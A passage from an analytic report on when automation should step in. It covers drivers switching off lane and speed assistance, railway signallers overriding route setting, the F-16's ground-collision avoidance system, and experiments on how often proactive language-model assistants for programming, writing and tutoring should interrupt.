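The United States has no such requirement, but IIHS is preparing to rate speed assistance. Under its draft *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026), testers switch the system off, restart the car and check whether it has come back on.

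### Why false alarms and misses change behaviour differently

Drivers learn from experience whether to respond to a warning system's alarms, which researchers call compliance, and whether to feel safe when it is silent, which researchers call reliance. Drivers have less reason to comply if most alarms are false, and less reason to rely on the system if it often misses real danger.

Suppose a driver crosses a lane marking without signalling 200 times in a year, and ten of these crossings are real drifts. System A warns at every crossing. System B stays silent when the driver is steering firmly, which removes most false alarms but also makes it miss two of the real drifts.

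| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 200 | 30 |
| Warnings that were needed | 10 (5%) | 8 (27%) |
| Real drifts without a warning | 0 | 2 |

Drivers have good reason to believe nothing is wrong when System A is silent, but little reason to react quickly when it beeps. They should take System B's warnings more seriously, but they cannot count on it to warn them.

Two experiments described earlier each show one of these effects. Gartenberg's drone operators looked less often at flashes that were usually wrong. Bailey's participants caught more gauge failures when the automation failed often, probably because they had learned to keep checking.

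In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley compared misses with false alarms. Thirty-two students did a tracking task while monitoring a system for faults with an automated aid. Aids prone to misses seemed to reduce only reliance. Aids prone to false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and harmed overall performance more. One explanation is that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to regard the whole system as poor, even when it is silent.

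Drivers can also get so tired of a car's false alarms that they turn the system off, and then they miss every later warning, including the ones they need. The designers of the F-16 fighter's ground-collision system, the subject of the next section, built it around avoiding unneeded activations.

### When switching off is reasonable

Switching off a system counts as disuse only if the system would have helped, so interpreting the counts above requires evidence from crashes. The evidence of a benefit is strong for automatic emergency braking. Cox and colleagues cite studies in which braking combined with a collision warning cut front-to-rear crashes by up to half. Lane departure warnings reduced the relevant crashes by only 3 to 11%, and systems that also steer did slightly better. But the results for steering are inconsistent. An IIHS study of Nissan Rogues found no significant effect of lane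 departure prevention on lane-departure crashes.

These studies may underestimate the benefit to drivers who leave the system on. If a study compares cars with and without the equipment, the first group includes drivers who have turned it off. Suppose half the drivers in that group had it on and crashes fell by 11% across the group. The reduction among those using it would then be about 22%, provided they were otherwise no safer than the rest. That assumption may be wrong, because people who keep safety systems on may also drive more carefully.

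The quality of these systems also varies between cars. Automotive Fleet describes IIHS track tests of how well four cars avoided crossing a lane marking by more than 35 centimetres. The Volvo S90 succeeded in every trial and the Chevrolet Malibu in 80%, but the Honda Accord and Ford Fusion each succeeded in less than 20%. Accord and Fusion owners who turned the system off gave up little protection. Drivers' choices seem partly to reflect such differences. In a 2019 study that Cox and colleagues cite, drivers were more likely to leave a system on if it steered earlier and prevented more drifts.

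Some drivers turn a system off only in certain conditions. In *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control*, Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue (2025) let 29 people use cruise control as they liked in a simulator. They used it for a smaller share of the time in complex traffic, but mental arithmetic made no significant difference. The brake pedal had no effect while this cruise control was on, so leaving the system off in dense traffic made sense.

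Drivers' own experience is a poor guide to the value of a system that prevents rare crashes. They may hear needless beeps every day but wait years for an intervention that matters, if one ever comes. When it does, they may be in no state to judge it. IIHS reported in 2017 that incapacitation, such as falling asleep or becoming ill, played a role in a third of lane-drift crashes. A driver who turns off an effective system because of the beeps is therefore making a mistake, even though the annoyance is real.

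Speed assistance raises another problem, because it annoys the driver while much of its benefit goes to other people, such as pedestrians. In the threshold formula, the driver bears all of *C* but receives only part of *B*, so switching the system off can be sensible for the driver even when it is a bad choice overall.

This is the best argument for the EU's decision to have the system turn back on at every start. Trials also support it. The IIHS protocol describes a Swedish trial with several thousand drivers in which every type of speed assistance reduced speeding violations. Cox and colleagues cite an estimate that widespread use of audible warnings would cut fatal crashes by about 5%. But a car that gets one in four speed limit changes wrong could provide much less of this benefit and annoy drivers more. Requiring accuracy at those changes would be better than making the system harder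 to turn off.

### Railway signallers who overrule the automation

Turning off a car's lane system removes all of its help. Some British railway signallers can instead overrule one decision and leave the rest to the automation. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, studied how these signallers use Automatic Route Setting, which sets routes for trains from the timetable and decides which late trains go first. The system does not show which route it will set next.

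The researchers watched 21 experienced signallers in 24 sessions of 90 minutes and recorded what they were doing every five seconds. A signaller chose not to use the automation in only one session. In the others, signallers kept it on but sometimes set a route themselves before it could act, or blocked it from part of the track. On average, they spent 48% of their time only monitoring and 9% intervening, though intervention ranged from 1% to 19%.

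Afterwards the signallers rated 19 statements about the automation. Those who intervened least were more likely to agree that they trusted it, could rely on it, and understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding matters more in real work than laboratory studies suggest, perhaps because a safety-critical system is already reliable enough.

The finding is plausible but uncertain. The comparison involved only eight signallers who intervened little and five who intervened a lot. The researchers ran 57 tests, comparing each of the 19 statements with monitoring, intervention and quiet time. Nine tests gave significant differences, when about three would be expected by chance. Signallers who intervened less were also more likely to agree that the automation gives explicit information about its intentions, although the researchers say it does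 not. Some of the answers may therefore reflect a generally favourable attitude rather than better understanding.

Balfe and colleagues define disuse too broadly by counting every intervention. A signaller may know something that is not in the timetable, or may see that the automation is about to delay a train. Setting the route by hand is then part of supervising the automation well. To identify disuse, they would have had to compare each intervention with what the automation would have done.

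Even so, the signallers' arrangement has an advantage over an off switch, because they could correct a decision they disliked without losing the automation's help with everything else. The EU rule permits cars to offer a limited version of this choice by letting the driver silence one speed warning.

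## Automation tuned to stay out of the way: ground-collision avoidance in the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an F-16 that is about to hit the ground, pulls it clear and then returns control to the pilot. Pilots can switch it off, just as drivers can switch off safety systems in their cars. Its designers gave not interfering with the pilot priority over avoiding collisions. The US Air Force credits the system with saving 12 pilots since 2014.

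Auto GCAS is not adaptive automation in the strict sense, because it responds to a physical danger and takes over only briefly. It does not measure workload and cannot detect whether the pilot is conscious. But it does force a handover. The Army pilots did worse with forced handovers, while most of the test pilots who tried Auto GCAS were comfortable with them.

### Why warnings were not enough

The system is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Fighter pilots can lose track of which way is up, or faint in a tight turn as the force drains blood from the brain. Suplisson (2015), in *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)*, cites a 2006 military study that found no statistically significant change in the rate of these accidents among American fighters in 40 years, despite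 better training and cockpit warnings.

A warning cannot help an unconscious pilot, and a disoriented pilot may respond to it wrongly. Warning systems also gave false alarms, and pilots quickly learned to ignore the warnings or turned the systems off, according to Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*.

### How the system decides

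*Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a 2009 presentation by Skoog, the NASA engineer who managed the project, describes the steps. The computer predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to escape now: a short delay, a roll until the wings are level, a pull-up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and a climb. It reads the height of the ground ahead from a stored map and keeps the highest point at each distance. If the escape path would soon come too close to the ground, the autopilot flies the escape and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

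The computer checks the escape path rather than the current course, so a steep dive toward a mountain does not trigger the system while there is still room to pull out.

Skoog lists three design criteria in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. "Do no harm" means that the system acts only when a recovery is reasonably certain not to make things worse. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) adds that the recovery must not injure the pilot, damage the aircraft or make it uncontrollable, and that the pilot must be able to intervene. If its sensor data cannot be relied on, the system does nothing, which leaves the pilot unprotected but avoids a mistaken recovery that could fly a sound aircraft into the ground.

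A system that never acted would meet the first two criteria, so the order makes sense only if the designer treats them as limits and prevents as many collisions as possible within them. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which introduces open-source versions of the software, explains that the second limit is needed because pilots turn off a system that constantly interferes, which leaves them unprotected.

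### How late is late enough

To apply "do not impede", the designers needed to know how late an automatic recovery had to start for pilots not to find it a nuisance. They measured this in flight between January and October 1997. Test pilots dived towards the ground and pressed a button that started the same roll and pull-up as the automatic system. They first pressed it at the height where they felt comfortable recovering, then repeated the dive and pressed it lower down. They rated their anxiety after each run.

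Suplisson reports the result as "time available", the number of seconds left before a recovery would no longer clear the ground. Pilots regarded a recovery that began with more than 1.5 seconds available as a nuisance, and 1.5 seconds became the earliest point at which the system may act.

The height at that point depends on the dive. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 500 knots (844 feet per second) over flat ground with its wings level. For a 5-g pull-up at constant speed, the height lost is

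height lost = (*V*² / *g*) × ln[(5 − cos γ) / 4]

where *V* is the speed, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and γ the dive angle. The aircraft also falls *V* sin γ feet in every second before the pull-up begins. This simplified calculation leaves out the time to roll and the safety margin above the ground, which the real system includes.

| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull-up (last possible recovery) | Height lost in 1.5 seconds | Pilot's last comfortable recovery |
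|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 80 feet | 220 feet | 300 feet |
| 30° | 730 feet | 630 feet | 1,360 feet |
| 60° | 2,600 feet | 1,100 feet | 3,700 feet |

In the 30-degree dive, an attentive pilot would therefore pull up no lower than about 1,360 feet. The system stays inactive above that height and must act before the aircraft descends to 730 feet. Koltai, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, describe the system as acting at exactly 1.5 seconds. In this dive, that would leave about 630 feet to spare at the bottom of the pull-up.

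The table also shows why the designers measured time rather than height. A system set to act at 1,400 feet would interrupt the 10-degree dive with about nine seconds to spare, but in the 60-degree dive it would act far too late to prevent the crash.

### Why waiting beats acting early

Auto GCAS can wait before it intervenes, but the threshold formula covers only the choice between helping now and not helping at all. With only those two options, the formula seems to favor much earlier action, because a saved life is worth a great many interruptions.

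Suppose 10,000 training dives reach the point where four seconds remain, and in one of them the pilot is unconscious. Acting then would interrupt 9,999 capable pilots to save one. If the system waits until 1.5 seconds remain, and all but one of the capable pilots have pulled up by then, it saves the same life with a single unneeded activation. Waiting raises the probability that a pilot who is still diving needs help from 0.01% to 50%, without any measurement of the pilot, because nearly all the capable pilots have already pulled up.

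Delaying the recovery makes it riskier, because an error in the map or the predicted path matters more when the aircraft has less height left. The delay works only as long as a late recovery is almost as reliable as an early one.

### Flight tests and saves

By 2009, according to Skoog, a research F-16 had made more than 2,500 automatic recoveries with over 40 evaluation pilots. In 1995 the system saved that aircraft from a real crash. Air Combat Command reports that a test programme ending in 2010 covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If those recoveries were independent and typical, the true failure rate was probably below about 0.2%.

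Deliberate dives show that the system recovers the aircraft, but not how often it would interrupt normal flying. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* describes how the team also flew low through the canyons of the Sierra Nevada to check this. Suplisson calls the results "nuisance-free", which is probably too strong for combat flying. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, whose project team included people who had tested the system on the F-16 and F-35, expect some nuisance activations in military use (*14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, 2024).

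By December 2014, the Air Force had the system on all its operational Block 40 and 50 F-16s. In one well-known save in 2016, a pilot training in Arizona fainted during a turn that reached 8 g. AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* describes his aircraft accelerating past the speed of sound, upside down in a 55-degree dive, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive.

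The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Each save depends on a judgment that the pilot would otherwise have crashed, which is easier to make than for a lane system because the aircraft is within seconds of the ground. The page gives no count of unneeded activations to compare with the saves. The page also states that the system can prevent 98% of these accidents, but that figure is a design goal based on past accidents, not a rate measured in service.

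### What test pilots said about trust

Koltai and colleagues used a questionnaire, interviews and observation to study 15 experimental test pilots, 14 men and one woman, who had worked with the system for a median of two and a half years. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) also reports interviews with 15 test pilots. Both papers come from the same project and probably describe the same people, so they are not independent evidence.

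Lyons and colleagues found that pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. Pilots also mentioned its reliability in tests and its use of the same recovery they learn in training. Eleven pilots marked on a graph how their trust had compared with what they thought the system could do. Most trusted it too little at first and ended only slightly below the right level.

Koltai and colleagues also asked the pilots to rate, on a ten-point scale, how much automation they would accept. Most chose level 7, at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the person what it did. But these pilots had helped develop the system, and Koltai and colleagues warn that this may have made them more positive than ordinary squadron pilots.

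There were signs of both misuse and disuse. Three of the 15 pilots said that having the system would change the way they flew, and one pilot reported being more comfortable flying lower because of it. If many pilots did this, it would offset some of the safety the system adds. Other pilots thought the system would be good for their colleagues but that they did not need it themselves, which could lead them to switch it off.

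The pilots disagreed most about two arrowheads on the head-up display, which move towards each other when the system detects a possible collision and meet when the recovery starts. The arrowheads remove the surprise of the takeover, and some pilots liked being able to see it coming and pull up first. Others feared that pilots would use the arrowheads to judge how low they could fly, since they show exactly where the recovery starts.

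### Why pilots accepted a forced takeover

The interviews directly support one explanation, that the system rarely takes control from a pilot who is coping. Its clear physical criterion also helps, because a pilot can see afterwards that the ground was close and the aircraft was still descending. Someone whom an EEG classifier has labelled "overloaded" has no comparable evidence to check.

The takeover is also short, and the pilot can override it. The Army pilots could not reverse a forced handover, and the system took tasks they could do themselves. An F-16 pilot gets the same job back within seconds, with little to catch up on. The interviews did not compare versions with and without these features, so they cannot show how much each one mattered.

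Another reason may be that pilots agreed to the takeover in advance. Pilots can decide on the ground what should happen if they are unconscious in flight and unable to consent. In Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight*, Skoog recalls pilots telling him that if they had only split seconds left, they obviously did not understand the situation, so "Take me out of the loop". Military commanders were harder to persuade.

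### Extending the system to other aircraft

The system went into the F-35 in 2019. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that it probably also prevented the loss of an F-22 in 2020, after the pilot became disoriented. In September 2026, Aviation Week reported that the US Navy would begin fitting the system to two of its carrier jets, the Super Hornet and the Growler.

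Slower aircraft need a different escape maneuver because a transport or light aircraft may be unable to climb over a ridge from close range but can often turn away. The versions that FAA VAIL Project describes therefore choose among climbing straight ahead, to the left or to the right.

LeClair and colleagues propose a way to certify the system for light aircraft. They measure its overall effect by a risk ratio:

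risk ratio = (crashes it cannot prevent + crashes it fails to prevent + crashes it causes) / crashes without it

If 100 crashes would happen without the system, and with it there are 15 that it cannot prevent, four that it could have prevented but didn't, and one that it causes, the ratio is 20/100, or 0.20. A system that left 40 of those crashes unprevented and caused 20 new ones would score 0.60, which still counts as an improvement because it is below 1. LeClair and colleagues therefore set a stricter limit on creating a danger than on failing to escape one, so that "do no harm" remains the first priority.

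They also propose a limit on nuisance activations of one per 1,000 flight hours in cruise over mountains. At that rate, a pilot who flew 100 such hours a year would have one about every ten years. For continuous flight close to mountains, they would allow up to one every ten hours. Their trial system had few nuisance activations in 53 flights, but those flights totaled only 61 hours, far too few to verify the cruise limit.

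A related emergency system, Garmin Autoland, lands a civilian aircraft when the pilot cannot. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports one real activation, which succeeded. Activations this rare cause little annoyance, but a single success is weak evidence of reliability.

### Where the approach stops working

A system that acts only at the last moment cannot prevent every accident. A wrong map or a failed sensor can make the recovery fail or keep it from starting. A pull-up cannot save an aircraft that is already too slow to climb. LeClair and colleagues note that a system may also be unable to prevent crashes with the landing gear down, because it has to stay inactive during landings. Flight 1951 was slow, low and set up to land, so a system of this kind would probably not have saved it.

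Timing help for mental overload is harder still, because overload has no clear limit like the ground. The F-16's computer can calculate when recovery will become impossible, and flight tests showed when an attentive pilot would act. There is no measurable point at which a platoon leader loses count of civilians. Waiting until performance drops would reduce unneeded help, but the leader might already have given a wrong order that late help could not undo. Auto GCAS can act late because it does not need the pilot to notice anything, whereas people seemed more likely to miss a late cue altogether, even with the drones, where the danger was physical.

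## AI assistants that offer help unasked

Writing and programming have no last safe moment like the F-16's, so software that offers help unasked has to guess from people's actions whether they are stuck. Microsoft's Office Assistant guessed so badly in the 1990s that people mocked it. In recent experiments, people responded better to assistants built on language models when the assistants spoke rarely, reacted to visible errors or used a marker that people could ignore. Some users abandoned an assistant that commented on every move.

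### Microsoft's Office Assistant

The Office Assistant, best known as the paperclip Clippy, appeared in Office 97. It grew out of Lumiere, a Microsoft Research project led by Horvitz, who later published the threshold rule. Lumiere estimated what users were trying to do and whether they needed help. Its evidence included their recent actions (such as searching through menus or pausing), the words they typed into the help box, and a profile of what they already knew.

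The product Microsoft shipped used this kind of inference to interpret typed questions, but it kept no lasting profile of the user. It followed simple rules for offering help unasked, so typing the opening of a letter brought up an offer to help write one. Users complained that it interrupted them and repeated offers they had already refused. Microsoft turned it off by default in 2001 and dropped it from Office 2007. A profile might have stopped the repetition, but the assistant would still have had to decide when to offer help.

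### Unasked help for programmers

Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, gave 18 computer science students three versions of a programming assistant built on GPT-4. The first answered only when the student wrote to it, in a chat message or a code comment. The second also sent messages and edited code unasked. The third did the same but had a cursor that showed where it was working and could attach conversations to particular lines of code. Each student wrote a small program with each version.

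| | Only answers | Acts unasked | Acts unasked, with visible cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt disruptive (1–7) | 1.6 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Student aware of what it was doing (1–7) | 6.6 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Time to take in each response | 34.5 seconds | 19.8 seconds | 18.7 seconds |

Students found both proactive versions significantly more disruptive than the version that only responded when asked. According to the paper's abstract, the visible cursor and attached conversations reduced disruption, but the difference in disruption between the two proactive versions was not significant (*p* = 0.13).

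The abstract also reports greater efficiency, but students took about 17 minutes per program, with no significant difference between versions. The evidence for the claim is the last row of the table and students' comments. Many of the unasked messages take little time to read because they only acknowledged finished code and asked whether the student wanted more help. The test also treated 857 exchanges as independent, although they came from only 18 people.

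The assistant acted unasked 398 times. Students engaged with it in 53% of cases, did not respond in 35% and found it disruptive in 12%. They engaged most often after they had pasted in several lines (73%), written a comment (69%) or run the program (67%). When it acted because they had finished a block of code, they ignored it about half the time.

Pu and colleagues report that most disruptions came while students were writing code they had already planned. That stage had the largest share, at 33%, but also 38% of all exchanges. Debugging had 26% of the exchanges but only 7% of the disruptions. By subtraction, planning, examining and tidying code had about 30% of the exchanges but 58% of the disruptions. In those stages, a programmer often has an idea in mind that the code does not yet show.

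There is better evidence of a benefit from a second programming assistant. *Need Help?* (Chen, Mozannar and Zhu, 2024) describes a chat assistant that makes suggestions based on the programmer's code. According to a summary in *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (Kotalwar, Purkayastha and colleagues, 2026), programmers were more productive with it than with an assistant that only answered, but they preferred it only when its suggestions were limited and spaced out.

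### How thinking can look like being stuck

The students' assistant offered help after 30 seconds without typing or cursor movement, and waited 30 seconds longer each time a student ignored it. Its designers wanted it to interrupt when mental workload was low. But students said long pauses usually meant they were working through a design or a problem, so the assistant tended to interrupt when workload was high. They preferred to try on their own before asking for help.

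Writers respond similarly to offers of help made when they pause. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, 2026), people ignored 64% of offers made after a pause, 56% of those made after the end of a sentence, and 35% of those made after they selected text and waited, which is close to asking for help.

Other systems monitor the user's body, though the signals they use are all ambiguous. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026) used mouse movements and skin conductance, which rises when people sweat. *Pro²Assist* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used smart glasses that record video and the movements of the wearer's head and hands.

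| Signal | What the system may infer | What else it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| A comment in the code | The programmer wants code to match | It is a note to themselves |
| Selected code | They want it explained | They are marking their place |
| A pause in typing | They are stuck | They are thinking or rereading |
| Silence while speaking | They don't know how to go on | They are choosing their words |
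| A long look at one spot | They don't understand it | They are checking it carefully |
| Head movement | They are looking for the next thing they need | Something else caught their eye |
| Higher skin conductance | They are overloaded | They are working hard and coping, or nervous |

The programming students reported the first three confusions. The others are plausible, but these experiments did not measure them separately. They resemble the problem at Delft, where software could not distinguish an air traffic controller's unfinished plan from an error.

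The guess is easier when a task has a fixed order, which writing an essay or a program does not. The smart glasses help with procedures such as making tea, where the tea bag has to be in the mug before it can steep, so the software can use the steps already completed as well as the current view. Xu and colleagues report that it timed its help up to 2.29 times as accurately as earlier systems, and that 18 of 20 people found it useful.

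### One programming problem, four policies

Suppose a programmer is writing a function that averages a list of ratings. Her loop skips the first rating, and she hasn't noticed. She knows her next line would fail if the list were empty, so she stops typing for 45 seconds to decide what the function should do in that case. She then adds a check for an empty list and runs a test, which fails because of the loop.

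In this invented example, a message takes 30 seconds of her time if it interrupts her work and 10 seconds if she reads it when she chooses. Without help, she spends two minutes looking for the fault in the loop before asking. The last column is for a programmer who works the same way but whose loop is correct.

| Policy | What happens | Time lost, faulty loop | Time lost, correct loop |
|---|---|---|---|
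| Speak at once | A message interrupts her at each problem line | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Wait for a 30-second pause | One message arrives while she is thinking about the empty list | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Show a quiet marker | She opens the one beside the loop when she is ready | 10 seconds, or 130 if she overlooks it | 0 |
| Wait to be asked | She searches, then asks | 130 seconds | 0 |

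In both columns, the programmer loses the least time with the marker, provided that she sees it. If programmers overlook it half the time, they lose an average of 70 seconds when the loop is faulty, more than they lose when the assistant waits for a pause.

The average time lost also depends on how often the loop is faulty. If the fault occurs in one function out of five, the programmer loses an average of 36 seconds when the assistant speaks at once, 30 when it waits for a pause, 14 when it shows a marker that programmers overlook half the time, and 26 when it waits to be asked. If finding the fault takes ten minutes instead of two, the average loss rises to 62 seconds with the marker and 122 with waiting to be asked, so interrupting is the better choice.

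The assistant could also wait until the test fails. By then she is looking for the fault anyway, so reading a message takes her only 10 seconds, and if the test passes, the assistant can stay silent. This fits the students' fairly good response to messages after they had run a program. Waiting works only for faults that a test reveals.

### Bodily signals and a threshold that adjusts itself

Liu and colleagues asked 32 people general-knowledge questions in four blocks of 20. The first block calibrated the software to each person. In the other three, the software estimated mental load from skin conductance, mouse movements and the known difficulty of the question. When the estimate passed a threshold, a pop-up offered help. Anyone who accepted could select part of the question for a language model to explain.

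The three blocks differed only in how the threshold moved. In one, it fell after the person answered wrongly without help, so that help would come more readily, and rose after the person refused help and answered correctly. In another, it moved in the opposite direction in each case. In the third, the adjustments were random.

| | Sensible adjustment | Reversed | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 62% | 51% | 55% |
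| Offers of help, out of 20 questions | 14.0 | 11.5 | 11.2 |
| Offers accepted | 9.8 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| System agreed with the person about needing help | 61% | 43% | 48% |

The 21% improvement in the paper's abstract is the rise from 41% in the calibration block to 62%. The gain over the badly timed versions, 7 to 11 percentage points, is a fairer measure of the effect of timing. People also reported less effort with the sensibly timed version. Across the whole experiment, 30 of the 32 people did not find the help disruptive, so its benefits here seem to have outweighed its drawbacks.

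The sensors may have contributed little, because all three versions used the same ones. The versions differed in feedback, including whether the last answer had been right, which an assistant in ordinary work would seldom know straight away. The sensible version also offered help on 70% of the questions, which is closer to constant support than to help at well-chosen moments. Some people came to depend on it, and one described waiting for help that never appeared.

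### A help button or a timer

Users can also set the timing themselves. Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, tested two ways of doing this with 66 people who solved sliding-block puzzles online. One group had a help button. Before each puzzle, another group chose a waiting time, and the AI made moves for them whenever they had been idle for that long. A third group had no AI. Participants started each puzzle with a budget of $3 and lost one cent per second and five cents per AI move. They received their average remaining budget as a bonus.

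The button and timer groups performed equally well and used about the same amount of help. The timer group gave the AI higher average ratings for helpfulness (5.0 against 4.1 out of 7) and for the quality of its help (4.8 against 3.8). These differences were significant only after Luo and colleagues adjusted for how much help people had used or how far they had got. Differences on three other scales were not significant even after adjustment. How help arrived may have affected how much people used, so the adjusted result is only suggestive.

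The AI did not pay for itself at these prices. People without it got about as far in the puzzles and finished with significantly more money than the timer group.

The button also let the researchers test how well pauses indicate that someone wants help. The pause before a request for help was typically longer than about 92% of the gaps between that person's moves in the same puzzle. A pause that is unusually long for a person is therefore a clue that they may want help. But some of their other pauses were even longer, and a timer would have offered help during those too.

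Help offered on a timer suits some people better than others. The researchers asked the group without AI when they would have wanted help. Of the 12 who planned their moves systematically, 10 wanted it only on request, while five of the nine who worked by trial and error wanted it after failed attempts. A designer could offer both options, but people would have to know which kind of solver they are to choose between them.

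### Better answers and better timing

The puzzle experiment also shows that people don't always recognize good help. The AI always followed the shortest solution, but eight of the 44 people who worked with it thought some of its moves were random or pointless. It gave no reasons for its moves, and several people asked for them.

Timing was the more common complaint in *Oops, Not Now* (Li, Maram and colleagues, 2026). Ten people with computer science degrees played a puzzle game that teaches parallel programming. One level included charts and maps of how other players had solved it, and the other had an AI helper that commented each time they linked two elements, with no minimum gap between messages. The comments were on by default, though players could turn them off.

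Four of the ten players objected to the unasked interventions, and at least five minimised or abandoned the helper. One player, who valued it overall, complained that it gave feedback after every update "even though you haven't finished your updates". Several of those who objected liked its explanations when they had asked for them. Others found the content generic or repetitive, so content was a problem as well as timing. Li and colleagues did not test the same helper with the unasked comments turned off, which would have separated the effects of timing and content.

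Advice that was correct when the model produced it can also be out of date by the time the person receives it. One player received advice about a piece that was no longer on the board. A larger model may give a better answer but take longer, and the person may have moved on by then.

A more capable model also finds more to comment on. If it reports every fault it finds, it will interrupt more often, and more of its messages will concern things the person was about to fix. It might use its ability to infer the person's plan to decide when to interrupt, but the screen may not show whether the programmer in the example has already noticed the empty list.

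Kotalwar and colleagues built a tutor that watched people's handwritten calculus through a phone camera and seldom interrupted, waiting after 96% of its 5,047 checks. It spoke up only for a clear, consequential error or when somebody had stayed at the same unfinished step for some time. It never treated a pause alone as a sign of trouble. The tutor used GPT-5.6 Sol, a far more recent model than the one in the students' programming assistant.

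Of the 117 adults in the experiment, 40 had a tutor that offered help unasked. The rest had a tutor that only answered when asked, with or without a view of the page. In 35 minutes, the proactive tutor sent an average of about four unasked messages per person, and 157 of the 167 messages pointed out an error. People who received unasked messages disagreed that the messages interrupted their work (2.5 out of 7) and agreed that the messages supported their progress (5.5). Twelve of the 40 wanted the tutor to step in more, including 11 who had already received unasked help.

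The experiment detected no difference in learning between the three versions of the tutor. After adjustment for earlier scores, people with the proactive tutor averaged 4.9 out of 9 on the final test, compared with 4.2 for people whose tutor could see the page but only answered questions. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 points or more. The evidence that the proactive tutor caused little annoyance is good, but its benefit for learning is unproven. People may have welcomed it because of what triggered its messages or because it sent few of them. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because no version sent messages more often or reacted to pauses.

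### Quiet markers over a week

Zhang and colleagues tried an assistant that was much less restrained but easier to ignore. Sixteen employees of a large software company spent a week writing with AI "partners" they had set up themselves, such as one that suggested evidence for a claim. When a partner had a suggestion, a small tag appeared beside the text and faded after 15 seconds. Clicking the tag opened the suggestion, which was phrased as a question.

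The week's 66 writing sessions included 1,100 tags, or about one a minute. This was roughly eight times the rate of the mathematics tutor's unasked messages, yet the writers rated the timing 7.9 out of 10 on average. They ignored 58% of the tags, and several said they liked how easy it was to ignore one and keep typing. But nobody knows how many of the unopened suggestions would have been useful.

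The writers could also choose when each partner might speak. They mostly kept the basic triggers broad, enabling pauses, sentence endings and selections together for 57% of the partners. They then used a written condition to limit when a partner spoke, for instance to moments when their language was too casual. Writers therefore had to predict what help they would need, and they were sometimes wrong. One recalled a partner staying silent at what would have been "a good time" for it to appear.

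Satisfaction rose by about a third of a point per session on a ten-point scale. This suggests that the partners' appeal wasn't only novelty, but it is weak evidence that acceptance lasts. All the writers already used AI at least weekly, and they were being paid to complete at least four sessions. They used 65% of the partners in only one session, so they had little chance to tire of any one of them. A week is also little time for repeated offers to wear people down, as Clippy's did.

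The figures for car systems are more informative on this point because they show which systems people leave on without being asked to use them. A comparable test of writing partners would run for months, let people switch each one off, and record whether the share of tags they open grows or shrinks.
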